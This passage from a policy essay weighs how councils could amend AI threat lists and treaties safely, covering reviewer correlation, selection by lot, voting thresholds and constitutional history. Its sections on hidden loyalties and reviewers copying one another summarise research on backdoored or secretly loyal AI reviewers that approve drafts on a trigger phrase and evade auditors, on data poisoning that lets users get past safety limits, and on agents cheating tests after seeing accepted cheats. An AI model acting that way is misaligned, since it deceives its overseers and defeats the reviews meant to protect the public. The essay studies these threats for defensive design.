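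Major states would probably still refuse to give up frontier research indefinitely. The baseline would also be very difficult to build into early chips, which would have to tell permitted work from forbidden work without outside help. A baseline that nobody can change will go out of date, like any fixed limit on training, and nobody could withdraw permission to run a particular model if researchers later found that it was dangerous. The drafters could let the approvers tighten the baseline, but then an adversary who captured the approvers could take away the uses the baseline was meant to protect.

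### Weekly signatures from three bodies

In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a scheme whose purpose is to stop everything. He would generally prefer to make people legally liable for the harm their AI causes. But if he were convinced that something stronger was needed, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two, to give people time to prepare for more dangerous AI.

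Industrial AI chips, but not consumer ones, would run only if they received a signature every week from each of three major international bodies, at least one with no military ties. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the signers couldn't keep one country's data centers running while shutting down another's. The chips could also require cryptographic proof that the signatures had appeared on a public blockchain. A similar requirement in Aarne and Petrie's design would expose secret extensions and make it harder for two approvers to hide an extension from the third.

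Any one of the three signers could stop every industrial AI chip in the world. In most procedures, an adversary can weaken the defense by capturing a single veto. In this scheme, a captured veto could only slow AI development, and an adversary who wanted dangerous training to continue would need to control or pressure all three signers. The scheme also has no detailed list of banned activities to corrupt, because the signers decide only whether the chips run.

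An adversary could still benefit from the ability to stop everything. A country with few AI chips would lose much less from a shutdown than a country whose economy depended on them, and a country with a secret stock of unrestricted chips might gain a decisive lead. Either could try to capture one signer or destroy its key. If each signer had a 10% chance of losing its key over ten years, there would be a 27% chance of at least one loss, so the designers would need a way to replace a lost key within a week.

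Weekly signing also leaves many opportunities for accidents. If the signers failed on average in one week in a thousand, there would be a 41% chance of at least one accidental stoppage in ten years, or about 520 weeks. Issuing several signatures in advance would reduce this risk but delay a deliberate stop. The more people relied on the chips, the harder it would be for an official to withhold a signature over a danger that most of those people couldn't see.

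Buterin argues that the ability to pause would do little harm until somebody used it, and that an all-or-nothing rule would make it hard to exempt militaries. He calls this scheme and liability temporary stopgaps, since a laptop in five years can probably do what takes a supercomputer today. Better training methods would shorten the pause further. If they improved sixfold each year, they would make up for a 90% cut in computing power in about 15 months and a 99% cut in about 31. This improvement would probably slow if researchers had fewer chips for experiments, but the estimates fit his aim of gaining a year or two.

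### Thirty days of emergency power

The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues lets the Director-General, who heads its technical body, immediately change the training thresholds, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of banned research if waiting would pose a security risk. After thirty days, the old list returns unless the Executive Council, where the United States and China each have a veto, approves the change.

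Suppose researchers discover a method that makes training ten times as efficient, and the Director-General lowers the ban's threshold from 10^24 operations to 10^23 to restore its original strictness. A Council member that secretly wants a weak defense can ask for further study until the thirty days run out, without disputing the evidence or proposing anything. The threshold will then return to 10^24, which now permits models as capable as those that used to need 10^25, and the member's developers will have lost only a month.

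The emergency power would help a lot if both members wanted a strong defense and just needed time to read the evidence. Against a hostile member, it would provide little more than a warning. Other countries could use the thirty days to lower their own limits, but they would still have to persuade or pressure the hostile member to do the same.

The hostile member could also act long before any emergency. The Council appoints the Director-General by consensus for four years and can renew the appointment once. Either member could therefore reject any candidate who seemed likely to use the emergency power, and a Director-General who wanted a second term would have good reason not to annoy either member. The article that creates the job doesn't provide for an acting head, so a member who blocked every candidate might leave nobody to declare an emergency.

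A Director-General might try to get around the veto by reissuing the same change on the thirty-first day. Governors in the Indian state of Bihar did something similar with ordinances, which were meant to be temporary laws for when the legislature wasn't sitting. Between 1967 and 1981 they kept 256 ordinances in force by reissuing them, some for up to 14 years. India's Supreme Court condemned the practice in 1986 as a fraud on the constitution. The treaty should state whether the Director-General can reissue a change. Allowing it could let one official govern indefinitely by emergency order, but banning it would let the hostile member defeat a change by waiting for it to expire.

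The thirty-day expiry also works badly if an adversary has captured the Director-General, because the draft doesn't restrict the emergency power to tightening the rules. A corrupt Director-General could claim that national security required a higher compute limit and raise it from 10^24 to 10^25. About 4,000 H100 chips could finish a run of that size in thirty days, and the model would still exist when the old limit returned. The drafters could prevent this by allowing emergency changes only if they make the rules stricter.

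They could also reverse the fallback, so that an emergency restriction stayed in force until the Council agreed to lift it. The hostile member could no longer defeat the restriction by stalling. But a mistaken restriction would then last as long as either member wanted it to, and the Director-General could in effect make permanent law with the support of one government. Extending the thirty days to a year would be a more modest change that gave researchers time to test the claimed danger, though a hostile member could still stall until the restriction expired.

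A better fallback might be a limit that falls every year on a published schedule unless the Council agrees to change it. A member that refused to agree to anything would then get a stricter limit and would have to negotiate for a looser one. If the schedule proved too strict, though, a cautious member could block a correction. To limit that risk, the Council could set the yearly cut near the low end of the estimates and use the emergency power for sudden discoveries. A hostile member could still let each emergency change lapse, but it could no longer weaken the ban as much by waiting.

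## Choosing reviewers who do not fail together

When reviewers disagree, they at least know that something is in doubt. A bad amendment is more dangerous when they all approve it because they read the same misleading study or trust the same expert. Adding reviewers helps little unless the new ones make different mistakes.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet worked out when a group judges better than its members. Suppose an odd number of people vote on a question with one right answer. Each has the same chance of being right, which is above one half. Their votes are independent, so knowing that one person is wrong doesn't change the chance that another is. The majority is then more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority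 in a group of five is right 84% of the time, and the majority in a group of 15 is right 95% of the time. If each voter's chance of being right is below one half, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that the theorem can still hold when jurors' votes are correlated, as long as the average correlation is low enough. But Kaniovski (2008) proved that when the correlation is positive, adding jurors can make a majority less reliable until the jury passes a certain size.

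A rule of thumb from survey statistics shows how much correlation costs. Let c be the average correlation between two reviewers' errors, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means the reviewers always err together. If each reviewer's error has variance v, the average of n reviewers' errors has variance

v(1 + (n - 1)c) / n.

For m independent reviewers it would be v/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent reviewers that the panel is worth:

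m = n / (1 + (n - 1)c).

| Reviewers on the panel | Worth if c = 0.05 | Worth if c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.2 | 2.3 |
| 15 | 8.8 | 2.9 |
| 50 | 14.5 | 3.2 |
| Unlimited | 20 | 3.3 |

Fifteen reviewers with a correlation of 0.3 provide about as much information as three independent ones. Doubling the panel to 30 would raise the equivalent number of independent reviewers only from 2.9 to 3.1, whereas halving the correlation among the original 15 would raise it to 4.8.

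Correlation also undermines high voting thresholds. Suppose all ten members of a council follow one adviser on 30% of proposals and judge the rest independently. If the adviser and the members each misjudge 20% of proposals, the correlation between any two members is 0.3, and a harmful change has a 6.1% chance of getting at least seven votes, compared with 0.09% if the members always judged independently. Requiring all ten votes would lower that chance only to 6.0%, but would raise the chance of blocking a warranted change from 14% to 68%.

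### Twenty-seven programs for one missile defense

Engineers sometimes have several teams write the same program separately, run all the versions and take the majority's answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently. Each version read radar data and decided whether an object was a threat that called for an interceptor.

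In Knight and Leveson's experiment, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification, with instructions not to discuss it. Each version had to pass 200 test cases before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more. Six versions never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight failed. If the versions had failed independently, there would have been only about 126 tests with shared failures.

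The students had made the same mistakes without copying. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases. More than one forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees. The shared faults appeared in programs from both universities, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several of them. Some parts of a problem may be hard in ways that lead different people to similar mistakes.

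Still, no more than eight programs failed on the same test, so a majority vote of all 27 would have been right every time. Redundancy worked, though less well than it would have if the programs had failed independently, and few projects can afford 27 versions. Knight and Leveson also chose their test cases at random, whereas an adversary would search for cases that most versions get wrong.

### AI reviewers make similar mistakes

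A council could cheaply run hundreds of AI reviewers on every amendment to a threat list. Organizations already use panels of AI systems to check facts and review code, according to *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026). Anyone who bases a safety claim on the votes of such a panel needs to measure how correlated those votes are, as *Bridging Dependence* (2026) argues, and the measurements so far are discouraging.

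*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so they would have matched a third of the time if they had picked among those at random. Models from the same company tended to make more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, so a council that used both would have nearly the same reviewer twice.

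*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) also found, across 130 models, that more capable models make more similar errors. The researchers had nine models grade the answers of 39 models. The graders favored models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, a large model in Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, but 67% of a more accurate Meta model's. If an adversary drafts an amendment with the same AI that a council uses to review it, the AI may miss the same flaws in review that it missed in drafting.

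Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the rule of thumb to nine models from seven companies. The models judged how pairs of sentences related to each other, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The models' majority vote was right 72% of the time, hardly better than the best single model, while independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Asking them to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

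Bigger panels did little better. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports that 21 AI judges, used to check product labels for online shops, were worth about 2.6 independent votes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 models were worth about two by the same kind of measure. Panels of people do better but are not independent either. Kohli drew ten human responses at a time and estimated that the ten were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes.

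Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on tasks such as code review and checking mathematical solutions. When they ran one model several times, its errors were nearly identical, so a thousand copies of one reviewer would add almost nothing. Models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6 in the underlying judgments behind their yes-or-no votes. In Li and Hai's simplest model, if each reviewer is right with probability p and this underlying correlation is ρ, even an infinitely large majority errs with probability

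Φ(-Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For reviewers who are right 80% of the time, a correlation of 0.6 leaves an error rate of about 14%, compared with 20% for one reviewer. Li and Hai also show that if errors are more alike on bad proposals than on good ones, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence than a split vote.

These tests mostly used questions with a fixed set of answers, and many of the models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models make fewer mistakes, which improves any panel. But if models' errors keep becoming more alike as models improve, the mistakes that remain will be harder for a second model to catch.

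Choosing reviewers for their differences can help. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two members. This raised their measure of diversity by 25% to 56% and made the majority slightly more accurate. The models they removed ranked in the top six individually, while the replacements ranked 15th or lower. A council that chose reviewers only by individual accuracy would miss these panels.

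### Hidden loyalties

An adversary could also deliberately make AI reviewers fail together. The 2026 conference paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without its operators, auditors or users being told. The actor could be a hostile state or an executive at the company that built the model.

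Such a model might review amendments normally until one contained a certain unusual phrase, and then report that the draft was harmless. An adversary who wrote an amendment could include the phrase to get the model's approval without bribing any official. The model's excellent record on other drafts would make that approval more convincing.

*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarizes an experiment in which Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained narrow loyalties into versions of Qwen. Auditors with realistic access, who could test the models' behavior but not look inside them, couldn't distinguish them from ordinary models. Asking the models directly never revealed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew roughly what kind to look for.

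An adversary may not need access to the developer's computers to plant something simpler. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, cite research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to put a back door in models of very different sizes. They also describe a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator who placed text in public code repositories. DeepSeek then trained its R1 model on that text, and users could exploit it to get around the model's safety limits.

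There is much less evidence of deliberate loyalty in a deployed model. In July 2025 users found that xAI's Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI, which Musk owns, said it had not intended this. The behavior shows how a model can favor one person without disclosing this to users, but it isn't evidence that anyone planned it.

*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* advises governments to buy AI from several vendors and to get the tools for testing it from somebody else. This would help against a corrupt employee at one company, but less against poisoned public text, which several companies may train on. The testing tools can also be given hidden loyalties. In one experiment, 32 poisoned examples were enough to put a back door in a safety classifier. Using more vendors also gives an adversary more places to plant a disloyal reviewer,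 which matters if any one reviewer can stop an amendment. An AI reviewer should therefore be able to raise an alarm that people must investigate, but not to veto an amendment by itself.

### When reviewers copy one another

Reviewers who start out different can become alike by watching one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this with AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision. Across 17 experiments, Vaid gave 20,111 agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. Correct code failed that test, so an agent could pass it only by cheating, which the instructions forbade.

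In one experiment, the agents worked in teams and could read a record of what their teammates had submitted. Of those who saw only honest work, 4% cheated, compared with 94% of those who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat. Rejecting cheats gave only partial protection. When Vaid added an AI reviewer, it rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

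Models differed a great deal. The effect appeared in every OpenAI model that Vaid tested, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but one honest warning in the team's chat reduced that to 12, and a second warning reduced it to two. Once the system had accepted a cheat, however, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

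Reviewing an amendment differs from writing code, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Even so, reviewers who see a vague definition approved might conclude that vague definitions are acceptable. A council could have reviewers submit sealed judgments before seeing anyone else's, then exchange warnings and vote again, with both votes on the record. This would take longer, and several people would have to read the whole draft instead of dividing it up. But it would use the reviewers' differences before discussion could erase them, and show who had changed their mind.

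### Reserved seats and separate majorities

Sealed judgments don't help if all the reviewers want the same thing. A council could reserve seats for people with opposed interests. A nine-member panel on AI training limits might have three members from AI companies, three from safety organizations and three from countries that own few chips. Each group may be biased, but the three are unlikely to all welcome the same bad amendment. Kaniovski found that negative correlation made a jury more accurate, which supports this idea. By the rule of thumb, two reviewers whose errors have a correlation of -0.5 are equivalent to four independent ones. Opposed interests would also make the panel slower to agree on a good amendment.

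Equal seats don't guarantee equal power. In 1528 the Republic of Genoa divided its ruling class into 28 groups and gave them equal representation through an elaborate voting system. In *Much ado about nothing*, Molinari simulated the rounds of voting and drawing lots and found that the system was heavily biased.

People may also lie to get a reserved seat. In citizens' assemblies, which fill quotas for different groups, people sometimes falsely claim to belong to underrepresented ones, according to *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024). They mostly claim identities that are hard to check, and usually act alone. An AI company could do something similar by funding a new institute with "safety" in its name and nominating its director for a reserved seat. Someone would then have to decide which organizations really represented safety, and companies would have a reason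 to try to control whoever made that decision.

Even with reserved seats, two groups can outvote a third. A council can prevent this by requiring a separate majority in each group. Suppose five of its ten members come from countries that make advanced chips and five from countries that don't. If a change needed any six votes, the chipmaking countries could pass it by winning over one member of the other group. If it needed three votes in each group, they would have to win over three.

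But any three members of one group could then block a change, whereas blocking one under the six-vote rule takes five members. If the members of each group always think alike, and each group misjudges one proposal in five independently of the other, a harmful change has a 4% chance of passing and a warranted one has a 36% chance of failing. If one group decided alone, each of these chances would be 20%.

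Members may also switch groups. The Northern Ireland Assembly requires separate support from unionists and nationalists for some decisions, and its members register as unionist, nationalist or other. In November 2001 David Trimble narrowly failed to get the unionist majority he needed to return as First Minister. Several members of the Alliance Party, which belonged to neither side, re-registered as unionists, and he won a second vote a few days later. They acted openly and wanted to save a peace agreement, but an adversary could use the same move. A council could stop it by fixing each member's group before anyone submits a proposal.

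### Venice and selection by lot

Drawing reviewers by lot makes it hard to know in advance whom to bribe. From 1268 to 1797, Venice used lots in the election of its doge, the head of the republic. The procedure seems designed to stop a family or faction from gaining permanent control, as Molinari (2020), in *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge*, observes. It went like this:

1. A lot picked 30 members of the Great Council, the assembly of nobles, and a second lot reduced them to nine.
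2. The nine elected 40 nobles, and a lot reduced those to 12.
3. The 12 elected 25, and a lot reduced those to nine.
4. The nine elected 45, and a lot reduced those to 11.
5. The 11 elected 41, who chose the doge with at least 25 votes.

The elections in between also required large majorities, such as seven votes out of nine. No two members of the same family could sit in the same group, which guarded against correlated votes.

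*Electing the Doge of Venice* (Mowbray and Gollmann, 2007) calculates how two rival factions among 480 nobles would have fared under the Venetian procedure. Corrupting just over half the voters would guarantee victory in an ordinary majority vote, but not under this procedure. A faction of 138, or 29%, would more often than not reach a stage where the larger faction had to negotiate with it. The smaller faction could also win outright. That may be acceptable when choosing a leader, but when amending a threat list, a minority could sometimes get a dangerous change approved.

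Suppose an adversary controls a fifth of a large pool of reviewers, and nine reviewers are drawn by lot for each amendment. The adversary has about a 2% chance of winning a majority on any one panel. If it can submit 50 amendments, each to a new panel, its chance of winning at least one majority is 63%. Requiring a second panel to confirm every change would reduce that to about 2%, but honest proposals would also have to pass twice. The council should also limit how often somebody can resubmit a rejected amendment.

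An adversary who can fill the candidate pool doesn't need to interfere with the draw. Venice restricted entry to its nobility around 1297, and 70 of the 75 doges chosen by this procedure came from families already on the Great Council that year. By the 17th century, people could buy their way into the nobility, according to *What is a good doge?* (2022).

Combining a lottery with quotas gives people another way to manipulate selection, by lying about their characteristics. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) reports that under two existing selection methods, lying can raise a person's chance of selection by almost 100 percentage points if the pool is large. It proposes a more random method that limits the gain from lying as far as possible. The organizers would also need random numbers that nobody could predict or choose, which Dual EC showed can be hard to guarantee.

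Selection by lot may also sacrifice expertise, because few AI experts have no ties to the industry. Ordinary citizens would be easier to find, but they would depend on experts to explain the amendment. If one expert briefed all nine, the panel could be worth little more than one reviewer.

### Rotation and staggered terms

Rotation limits how long a corrupt reviewer remains useful to whoever corrupted them. The OPCW, the chemical weapons agency, generally limits its staff to seven years to avoid a permanent bureaucracy. But a reviewer may need years to learn how adversaries hide loopholes, and would then have to leave. Short terms can also make a future job in industry more tempting.

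Rotation also exposes more people to temptation. If a seven-member panel changes completely every year, 70 people will serve over ten years. If each has a 2% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least one is corrupt rises from 13% for a single panel to 76% for all ten. A single corrupt member matters little if an amendment needs several votes, but a lot if that person can leak a dangerous genetic sequence or warn a developer about a coming ban.

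Staggered terms keep an adversary from replacing everyone at once. On a seven-member panel with seven-year terms and one seat opening each year, an adversary who controls appointments still gets a majority in four years. Honest officials who then regain control need another four years to end that majority, because the first three seats to open are ones the adversary never filled. A rule for removing corrupt reviewers early would shorten the delay, but an adversary could use it against honest reviewers.

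Staggered terms can fail to spread out appointments if members leave early. Governors of the US Federal Reserve have staggered 14-year terms, but many leave long before they end, so a president can often appoint more governors than the schedule suggests. An adversary could create vacancies on a review panel by offering its members better jobs. If each replacement serves only the rest of the old term, as at the Federal Reserve, the adversary at least can't use an early vacancy to start a new full term.

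A council can test whether reviewers chosen in any of these ways judge differently by planting flaws in practice amendments and recording which reviewers miss each one. If a company's engineer and a safety campaigner keep missing the same flaws, the panel is less diverse than it looks. The practice amendments would have to look like real ones, and people from outside the panel should design them, since reviewers who share a blind spot won't think to test for it.

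## Separate rules for adding, removing and changing the rules

A council must also decide how many of its reviewers have to agree. The International Whaling Commission and the Wassenaar Arrangement each use one threshold for both tightening and loosening their lists. A single threshold suits a threat list badly because wrongly leaving something off can do far more harm than wrongly keeping something on. Millions of people could die if an engineered pathogen is missing from the list, whereas listing a harmless laboratory technique slows researchers down and makes some patients wait longer for a treatment.

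### Fifteen seats and three rules

Suppose a body of fifteen can require 8 votes for every change, 12 votes for every change, or 8 votes to add an entry and 12 to remove one. By the usual arithmetic of passing and blocking, an adversary whom all the other members opposed would need this many seats:

| Rule | To force a harmful removal | To block a needed addition | To force a harmful addition | To block a warranted removal |
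|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 votes for everything | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 12 votes for everything | 12 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| 8 to add, 12 to remove | 12 | 8 | 8 | 4 |

If every decision requires 12 votes, four hostile members can keep a new danger off the list. The split rule protects existing entries just as well, but an adversary needs eight seats to block an addition.

A short calculation shows why honest members might also want different thresholds. Suppose each member independently judges an entry correctly with probability 0.7. Every vote for removal then multiplies the odds that the entry is mistaken by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and every vote against removal divides them by the same amount. If r of the fifteen vote for removal, the odds change by a factor of

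(7/3)^(2r - 15).

Eight votes multiply the odds by only 2.3, while 11 multiply them by about 380 and 12 by about 2,050. If the odds start even, and removing a sound entry does 1,000 times as much harm as keeping a mistaken one, the body should remove an entry only when at least 12 members agree. By the same reasoning, it should add an entry if four members think the activity is dangerous. But a four-vote rule would let four hostile members list anything they liked, so eight votes is a reasonable compromise for additions.

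The split rule makes mistaken entries harder to remove. If each of the fifteen reviewers sees with probability 0.7 that an entry is mistaken, they will remove it 95% of the time under the 8-vote rule but only 30% of the time under the 12-vote rule. However, the 12-vote rule also reduces the chance that they remove a sound entry from 5% to about 0.01%.

If the list gains two mistaken entries every year and the reviewers consider each one once, about 28 will remain after 20 years under the 12-vote rule, compared with two under the 8-vote rule. Considering the same entries again would help only if the reviewers had learned something new or been replaced.

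An adversary can also add false entries on purpose. A government that controlled eight votes for one afternoon could list a rival's harmless industry as a threat. It would then need to keep only four of those votes to block the entry's removal.

### Getting mistaken entries off the list

Letting emergency additions expire would keep some mistakes from becoming permanent, but ordinary entries need another way off the list. The body could let eight votes grant a trial exemption, under which a few named users carry on the listed activity for a year while inspectors watch. If the results raised each reviewer's chance of recognizing a mistaken entry from 70% to 90%, the chance of getting 12 votes to remove it would rise from 30% to 94%.

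A trial can also cause the harm that the entry was meant to prevent. Trials are much better suited to a laboratory technique that inspectors can stop at any time than to a training run, which leaves a model behind. An adversary with eight seats might renew the same trial every year, so a renewal should require 12 votes.

Narrower entries would leave fewer mistakes to correct. A ban on training large models on "biological data" would stop work on crop diseases and heart scans, but a ban naming the genetic sequences of certain viruses would not. Developers can work around a narrow entry more easily, but under the split rule the body can widen it with eight votes, while narrowing a broad one takes 12. This is a good reason to start with narrow entries, unless evading the entry even once would cause irreversible harm.

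Narrowing an entry has to count as removal, or an adversary could disguise a removal as an addition. For example, it could propose a new entry, "medical models above 10^24 operations, subject to annual reporting", that legalizes something the list used to ban. The body should judge an amendment by its effect and require 12 votes for anything that makes a forbidden activity legal. If an amendment permits one activity and bans another, members should vote on the two parts separately. Separate votes make some honest bargains harder, since a government may accept a new ban only in exchange for an exemption.

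People harmed by a mistaken entry could also appeal to a separate panel. If the panel could delete entries itself, an adversary would try to capture it. A safer rule would let the panel order a new vote in which the entry stays only if eight members support it. Four members could then no longer protect a mistaken entry on their own. However, an adversary that had captured the panel would need only eight seats, instead of 12, to remove a sound entry.

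### Rules that move only one way

Nobody can abuse a kind of change that the procedure doesn't allow. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie describe a ratchet for AI chips, under which the rules could only become more permissive. Designers could build it easily by letting owners ignore updates, since an owner would then install new rules only if they allowed something extra. A government could buy the chips without worrying that a later update would make them report to a foreign authority.

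In most cases, though, drafters will want to start with fairly loose rules and tighten them if evidence of a danger grows. This ratchet would prevent that. It would also stop anyone from making owners install a repair if the original rules failed to block something they should have.

Aarne and Petrie think a list of safe activities, instead of dangerous ones, might suit the period after a major AI disaster, when governments agreed that the danger was real but had little idea how far it extended. The chips would at first block every computation above a moderate size, and the approvers would then permit particular kinds of work as they became confident in them. Data centers that only ran approved models could receive the restricted chips first, and research could gradually move onto the chips after a pause.

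Even then, the approvers could put some pressure on owners who refused updates. Chips used for research could block the transfer of an advanced model to any chip that couldn't prove it was running newer rules. An owner could keep the old rules but would have to do without the latest models. The main weakness is that better training methods could make computations below the original limit dangerous.

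If the list could only be tightened, no one could delete an entry, but every mistaken entry would be permanent. An adversary who held eight of the fifteen seats for a day could permanently ban a rival's industry or the inspectors' own tools. Even a list of poisons needs exceptions. The Chemical Weapons Convention puts nitrogen mustards in its most tightly controlled schedule but allows doctors to use small quantities of one to treat cancer. A tighten-only rule makes sense only for an activity that has almost no legitimate use and a definition unlikely to go out of date.

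### A fixed core and an amendable annex

Drafters can make part of a defense hard to change and the rest easy to change, as they did with the Chemical Weapons Convention and its annex. An AI treaty could put its purpose, the inspectors' powers and the amendment procedure in a fixed core, and put the thresholds and technical definitions in an annex that members could revise every year.

An adversary who can't change the core may be able to make it ineffective by changing the annex. If the core bans "dangerous training runs" and the annex defines them as runs above 10^30 operations, the ban covers almost nothing. The core therefore has to limit the annex, for example by stating the highest threshold the annex may set.

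In March 1933 the German Reichstag used the constitution's two-thirds amendment procedure to let Hitler's government make laws without parliament, after the authorities had arrested many of the Communist deputies and driven others into hiding. Germany's present constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, forbids amendments that would affect certain principles, including human dignity, democracy and the division of the country into states (Article 79(3)). Two thirds of each chamber can amend the rest of the Basic Law, and they have done so more than 60 times.

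Someone still has to interpret an unamendable clause. In 1970 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered an amendment that allowed secret surveillance and let parliament replace court review with a supervisory body of its own. Five judges found it compatible with Article 79(3), the Basic Law's unamendable clause, and three disagreed. Article 146 also lets the German people replace the whole Basic Law, including that clause.

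Individual entries on a threat list are poorly suited to this kind of protection because they go out of date. A duty to publish every amendment, or a rule that no government can exempt itself from inspection, will probably be as useful in 50 years as it is now.

### How Hungary repealed its four-fifths rule

A strict rule provides little protection if an easier procedure can repeal it. In April 2010 the Hungarian party Fidesz and its Christian Democratic ally won 53% of the vote. The electoral system gave them 263 of parliament's 386 seats, or 68% (Scheppele, 2013). Parliament had only one chamber, and two thirds of its members could change the constitution in a single vote.

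According to Jakab and Sonnevend (2013), in *Continuity with Deficiencies*, Hungary kept its constitution easy to change in 1989 so that the country's first freely elected parliament could write a new one. The parties never agreed on a text. In 1995, under another government with a two-thirds majority, parliament added a safeguard requiring four fifths of its members to approve the detailed rules for drafting a new constitution.

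Four fifths was 309 votes, 46 more than Fidesz and its ally had. But the safeguard did not explicitly require four fifths for its own repeal. One month into its term, the new government repealed it with a two-thirds vote.

The political theorist Andrew Arato argued at the time that the repeal was invalid, in I-CONnect's *Arato on Constitution Making in Hungary and the 4/5 Rule* (2011). He reasoned that the safeguard implicitly protected itself, because it would be pointless if parliament could repeal the four-fifths requirement with a two-thirds vote. He pointed out that Germany's Article 79(3) doesn't explicitly protect itself either, and neither does the US Constitution's clause guaranteeing each state an equal vote in the Senate unless it consents to lose it. Lawyers nevertheless treat both as protecting themselves.

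In a second drafting flaw, the parliament that created the safeguard put its expiry date in an accompanying law instead of the constitution. Arato took the repeal as evidence that Fidesz considered the safeguard still in force. He thought the Constitutional Court could have reviewed at least the procedure. But the court had held that an amendment becomes part of the constitution and so can't violate it, and the opposition hadn't brought a case.

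Arato's interpretation fits the safeguard's purpose better, but nobody who could enforce it did. The drafters could have avoided the argument by adding "including this paragraph".

New Mexico's constitution has a similar gap. One section of its amendment article prohibits changes to another section except through a constitutional convention. The philosopher Peter Suber recounts in *Paradox of Self-Amendment* that the state's attorney general concluded in 1970 that an ordinary amendment could repeal the protecting section, because that section didn't protect itself. Voters rejected repeal three times, so the protection survived.

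The same weakness could defeat the split rule for the threat list. If eight of the fifteen members can change the voting rules, they can lower the threshold for removals from 12 votes to eight and then remove any entry. The 12-vote threshold therefore protects the list only if changing it also takes at least 12 votes. Eight members could also get around the threshold if they can create new seats and choose who fills them. They would need only four friendly newcomers to reach 12 votes, or 20 if the rule requires four fifths of the members instead of a fixed 12.

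Raising a threshold should also be difficult. A faction with eight votes might list a rival's industry and then, just before losing its majority, raise the removal threshold from 12 to 15. The body could prevent this by requiring any proposal to raise a threshold to win as many votes as the new threshold demands. Sweden's new two-thirds rule would have met this requirement.

Without such a requirement, voting rules may tend to become more rigid. Eight members can adopt a 12-vote rule under an 8-vote rule, but 11 members who later regret it can't change it back. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025) belongs to a line of research on whether people using a voting rule to choose among rules would select that same rule. The economist Semih Koray proved in 2000 that, under fairly broad assumptions, only a dictatorship would always be selected this way. Later researchers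 found other rules that would be selected in more limited circumstances. Surviving a vote is therefore weak evidence that a rule is good.

### After the new constitution

Fidesz amended the old constitution 12 times in its first year and then replaced it. Scheppele reported that parliament had a month to debate the new text and that only the governing bloc voted for it. She concluded in 2013 that the government had given itself absolute power. Jakab and Sonnevend had earlier found valid reasons for concern, but no basis in the text's wording for talk of an emerging dictatorship. Much of the danger came from what the same majority could do after adopting the text.

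The governing party also used its two-thirds majority to protect ordinary policies. Beáta Bakó argues in Verfassungsblog's *The Big Lie of Two Thirds Majority* (2026) that the party put matters such as pensions and some tax rules into laws that only two thirds of parliament could change, expecting that a later government wouldn't have enough votes. A temporary majority on a threat-list council could likewise make entries that hurt its rivals hard to remove.

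Sadurski (2026) notes in *Magyar's Constitutional Moment* that the opposition party Tisza won 54% of the vote and 70% of the seats in April 2026. Tisza therefore now holds the power that Fidesz used. Bakó says the threshold for constitutional amendments is too easy to reach, and suggests also requiring approval from outside parliament, such as a referendum, and making elections more proportional. A threshold of two thirds of the seats can't guarantee broad agreement if a party can win that many with slightly more than half of the vote.

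Tisza plans a more proportional electoral system that would make such majorities less likely (HNonline.sk, *Maďarsku hrozí ústavný chaos. Tisza už chystá reformu, ktorá zmení politické pravidlá*, 2026). Prime Minister Péter Magyar has promised a new constitution by 2030 and said a referendum must confirm it (Ancsy, *Magyar Péter*, 2026). In December the government opened a draft law on how to write that constitution for public comment until 15 January (Molnár, *Már lehet véleményezni az alkotmányozási folyamatról szóló jogszabályt*, 2026). Settling the process before the text is sensible, but the new process will need better protection than the four-fifths rule had.

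### Can a rule amend itself?

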